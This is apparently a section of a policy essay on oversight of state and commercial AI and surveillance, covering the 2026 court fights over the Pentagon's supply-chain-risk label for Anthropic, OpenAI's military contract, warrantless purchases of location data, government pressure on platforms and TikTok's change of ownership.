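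Governments exempt the systems that are hardest to examine. The White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but its rules leave out national security systems. Outsiders can still use purchasing records, as Beraja and colleagues did to study Chinese police and Privacy International did to study intelligence agencies. Requiring governments to publish more contracts would therefore improve oversight even if overseers gained no new powers.

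### Why the remedies don't transfer

Fines can deter a company because its owners lose the money. When a court fines a police force, taxpayers pay, including the people the police wronged, and the officials who chose the system may lose nothing. The money may also move from one public account to another. The AI Act lets each EU country decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined. An agency has more to fear from losing a power, a budget or a prosecution, so a judge's refusal to accept a system's match as grounds for arrest may change police behaviour more than a fine would.

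Consumer choice does even less, since nobody can switch to another border agency or leave a secret watchlist.

Warrants and votes on purchases suit decisions that an official can describe in advance, such as searching one person's messages or buying 23 cameras. They suit social media feeds poorly. A feed makes billions of small choices a day, none based on suspicion of a particular person, and it changes whenever engineers adjust a weight, so a judge would have no specific decision to approve. Most users have also agreed to use it. A legislature can set general rules for feeds, such as a different default for children, but approving each ranking system before launch would give officials a say in which political posts people see. China already assesses chatbots before launch, and they often refuse to discuss politics.

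## Governments and AI companies as customers, suppliers and opponents

Social media feeds and state surveillance need different remedies partly because their operators want different things. But companies and governments also do business with each other. Flock sells licence-plate cameras to police, and Chinese facial recognition companies produced more software for shops after winning police contracts. If companies profit from what security agencies want, a remedy that addresses only one incentive may fail because the other can still cause the same harm. Governments and their suppliers can also come into conflict, as the US military and one of its AI suppliers did in 2026.

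### What Anthropic refused to allow

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the military awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that a model used autonomously in war could identify a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it are met, and launch the strike.

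Both limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a human. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection, because the law may allow surveillance that was impossible when it was written.

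On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei draft contract language and told him "we are very close here".

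### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from a 2010 measure on military technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
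| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memo, where he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government didn't answer Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't reach a model after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted. She also found that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

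The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, interpreted the 2018 law to cover a supplier with good motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military can't use old versions forever. The majority also found that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

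The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the narrower law, but they conflict on speech. Katsas pointed out, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the Department kept giving it work, and that the Department acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin replied to a similar argument that the government had to show it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it hadn't shown this.

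Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement, so the timing can't settle the matter. The earlier contracts support Katsas's view, while the memo's complaints about the press support Lin's.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to pause the exclusion, so it has stayed in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases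 since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

### Whether a supplier may limit military operations

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, and that a supplier that forbids some uses takes part of that decision away from them. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a company keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on it as a supplier, because commanders then can't be sure what the software will do. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

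Two episodes explain why officials worried about this. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. And after the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Anthropic described this as a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that he had no objection to that use. Still, a commander can't wait for a company to approve an exception. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

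Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier, so its case doesn't require a company to control the military. A manufacturer also knows things about its product that a buyer may not, including where it fails. If Claude misidentifies targets too often, refusing to sell it for targeting protects soldiers as well as civilians.

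Both courts accepted that the Department could stop buying Claude. The dispute was over whether it could also label the company a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the law covered subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA fears that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies, whose members have an interest in keeping control of their contracts.

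The label greatly increased the revenue Anthropic could lose by refusing. Losing the $200 million agreement would have cost it at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. The estimate is the company's own, but more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor for a government project.

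A company that cared only about this year's revenue would have accepted the Department's terms, so the commercial incentive and the state's security objective mostly favored the same outcome in this dispute. Anthropic resisted both, perhaps out of conviction and perhaps also because a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff.

The government depends on Anthropic too. Lin noted that in April, while the dispute was in court, officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model for cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

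### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with it to supply AI for classified work. OpenAI accepted use of its AI for "all lawful purposes" but said the contract ruled out using it for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions about people.

According to the parts of the contract that OpenAI published, the Department may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, the two sides added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

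Anthropic's prohibitions applied regardless of what the law allowed, while the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract depends on what law and policy require. That limit could be weak because the Department writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limit. The surveillance clause is stronger, but the word "intentional" could exempt data about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell how much protection the contract gives.

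OpenAI also kept some practical control. It runs the models in the cloud, maintains its own safety filters, and has staff with security clearances working on the project. This control may be more effective than written terms alone, since Anthropic had no means of enforcing its terms. Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a staff memo that became public.

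The comparison also weakens the government's claim that Anthropic posed a special technical danger. OpenAI also trains its models and can change how the next version behaves. If that ability makes a supplier a supply chain risk, every AI company with a military contract could be one.

### Why refusal is weak protection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic in court. In the foundation's article *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) argues that the government shouldn't penalise a company for refusing to carry out mass surveillance, but also that people's exposure to surveillance shouldn't depend on companies' choices. He points out that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's decisions about how others may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

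The events of February support him. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised the same concerns. Within days, the Department had a new agreement with one of them. One company's refusal protects people only if every capable competitor also refuses, or if its product is so much better that the government won't do without it. A company can also change its mind when its finances or leaders change, and the people affected have no vote on the decision.

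Still, the public learned from the refusal that the military wanted no contractual limit beyond the law, and the criticism that followed probably helped to get the surveillance clause into OpenAI's contract. A company that is free to refuse and explain why can alert legislators to a gap in the law. But only legislation can close the gap for every supplier, and lawmakers often exempt national security from AI rules.

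### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

One of those gaps concerns data that companies collect for advertising. Many phone apps share a user's location along with an identifier for the phone. Data brokers gather these records from thousands of apps and sell them. A buyer can draw a circle around a mosque or a clinic, list the phones that were there, and follow each one home. The records don't include names, but a phone that is at one address every night usually belongs to someone who lives there.

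In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a long record of someone's location from a phone company. Some agencies concluded that the rule didn't apply if they bought similar data. In a January 2021 memo to Congress, the Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed that it bought phone location data and didn't think it needed a warrant to use the data. The agency kept the American data separate and said that staff had received permission to search it five times in two and a half years.

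The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2023 that three of the department's agencies, including the border and immigration services, had broken privacy rules when they bought and used such data. One employee had used it to track co-workers.

Commercial and state incentives reinforce each other here. Advertisers pay for a tracking system that few legislatures would have agreed to build, and government agencies give data brokers more customers. The arrangement also helps both sides avoid their usual checks, because an agency can buy data without convincing a judge, and users who dislike the tracking can't punish a broker they have never heard of.

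AI makes the data that agencies buy more useful to them. An agency with 20 analysts can make only limited use of a list of a million phones, but a model could search the whole list for unusual patterns. Such a search might be lawful, in which case a ban on mass surveillance could prevent it but a promise to obey the law would not.

Defenders of warrantless police purchases from data brokers argue that police shouldn't need a warrant for records that a marketing firm can buy. They also point out that a ban on these purchases would leave foreign governments free to buy the same records through a front company. These arguments have some force as reasons to restrict the brokers, but they are weaker as reasons to let police buy from them, because police, unlike marketing firms, can arrest people.

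Internal auditors caught these purchases, but only after the fact. Consumer protection law has also had some effect. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission moved to stop the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. But the order made exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it restricted the companies more than their government customers. A warrant requirement would apply directly to the agencies. The House of Representatives passed one in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but that Congress ended without a Senate vote.

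### Pressing platforms to change what they show

Governments can also influence what a feed shows without buying anything. In 2021 officials in the Biden administration repeatedly, and sometimes angrily, urged social media companies to remove false claims about Covid-19 and vaccines. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in 2024 that officials had pressed Meta for months to take down posts, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. He also accepted that Meta itself had decided what to remove.

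In October 2025 the Trump administration's Justice Department contacted Facebook about a group whose nearly 80,000 members shared sightings of immigration officers around Chicago. Facebook removed the group, and Attorney General Pam Bondi publicly took credit, saying that people were using it to target officers. Meta said the group had broken the company's rules against coordinated harm.

In such cases, the company and the government start with opposed incentives. The company would usually prefer to keep a lively group or an outrageous claim because it holds attention, but a government can make keeping it expensive. Suppose a group earns a company $1 million a year, and a hostile government could cost the company $100 billion through a lawsuit or a new law. If keeping the group for a year raises the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 100,000, the company loses money on average. A company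 can make this calculation without an explicit threat from officials. When Facebook removed the Chicago group, the Federal Trade Commission was asking a court to break Meta up, though nobody has shown that the removal and the lawsuit were connected.

Some contact of this kind is useful. A health agency may know that a supposed cure is poisonous, and police may know that a post reveals where a witness lives. American law therefore lets officials persuade but not coerce. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator couldn't use her power over insurers to punish a group for its views. Lin relied on that decision in Anthropic's case because the government had also targeted a speaker's business relationships there.

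Courts are the main form of oversight here, but users have trouble getting their cases heard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over the Covid-19 campaign. The Supreme Court dismissed the request for an order against the officials without deciding whether they had gone too far, because the users hadn't shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own rules, caused the particular restrictions they complained of. This was hard to show because only the company and the government knew what had passed between them. Anthropic was better placed to sue because Hegseth had announced the punishment on X. If governments had to publish their requests to platforms, users would have a better chance of proving such a case.

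### Who controls TikTok's American feed

The US government forced a change in TikTok's ownership. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up control of the app in the United States or face a ban. Lawmakers feared that China's government could demand data on some 170 million American users or quietly influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk to users' data, without relying on the fear of manipulation.

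Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took over the US app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture is responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, which Oracle stores, and for deciding which posts break the rules. ByteDance still handles advertising and online shopping.

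The commercial and state incentives were opposed at first, because the government was forcing a company to give up control of one of its most valuable products. For the new investors, the incentives reinforced each other, because a security law gave them the chance to buy it. The change of ownership did little about the commercial incentive, since the American feed still earns money from attention and a system retrained on American data can be just as hard to stop using.

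The new arrangement reduces the Chinese government's influence but may increase the American government's. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, and the company has large government contracts. Trump joked in September 2025 that he would make TikTok's feed "100% MAGA" if he could, then said it would treat everyone fairly. Days after the takeover, users complained that TikTok was suppressing posts critical of immigration raids. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. A technical fault is plausible because users reported problems with many kinds of video. The complaints alone can't show that anyone changed the ranking on purpose.

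Comparing what similar accounts saw before and after the retraining would provide better evidence, but the 2024 law doesn't require it. The law lets the president decide whether a sale has ended foreign control, and it doesn't assign an independent body to check what the new owners do with the feed.
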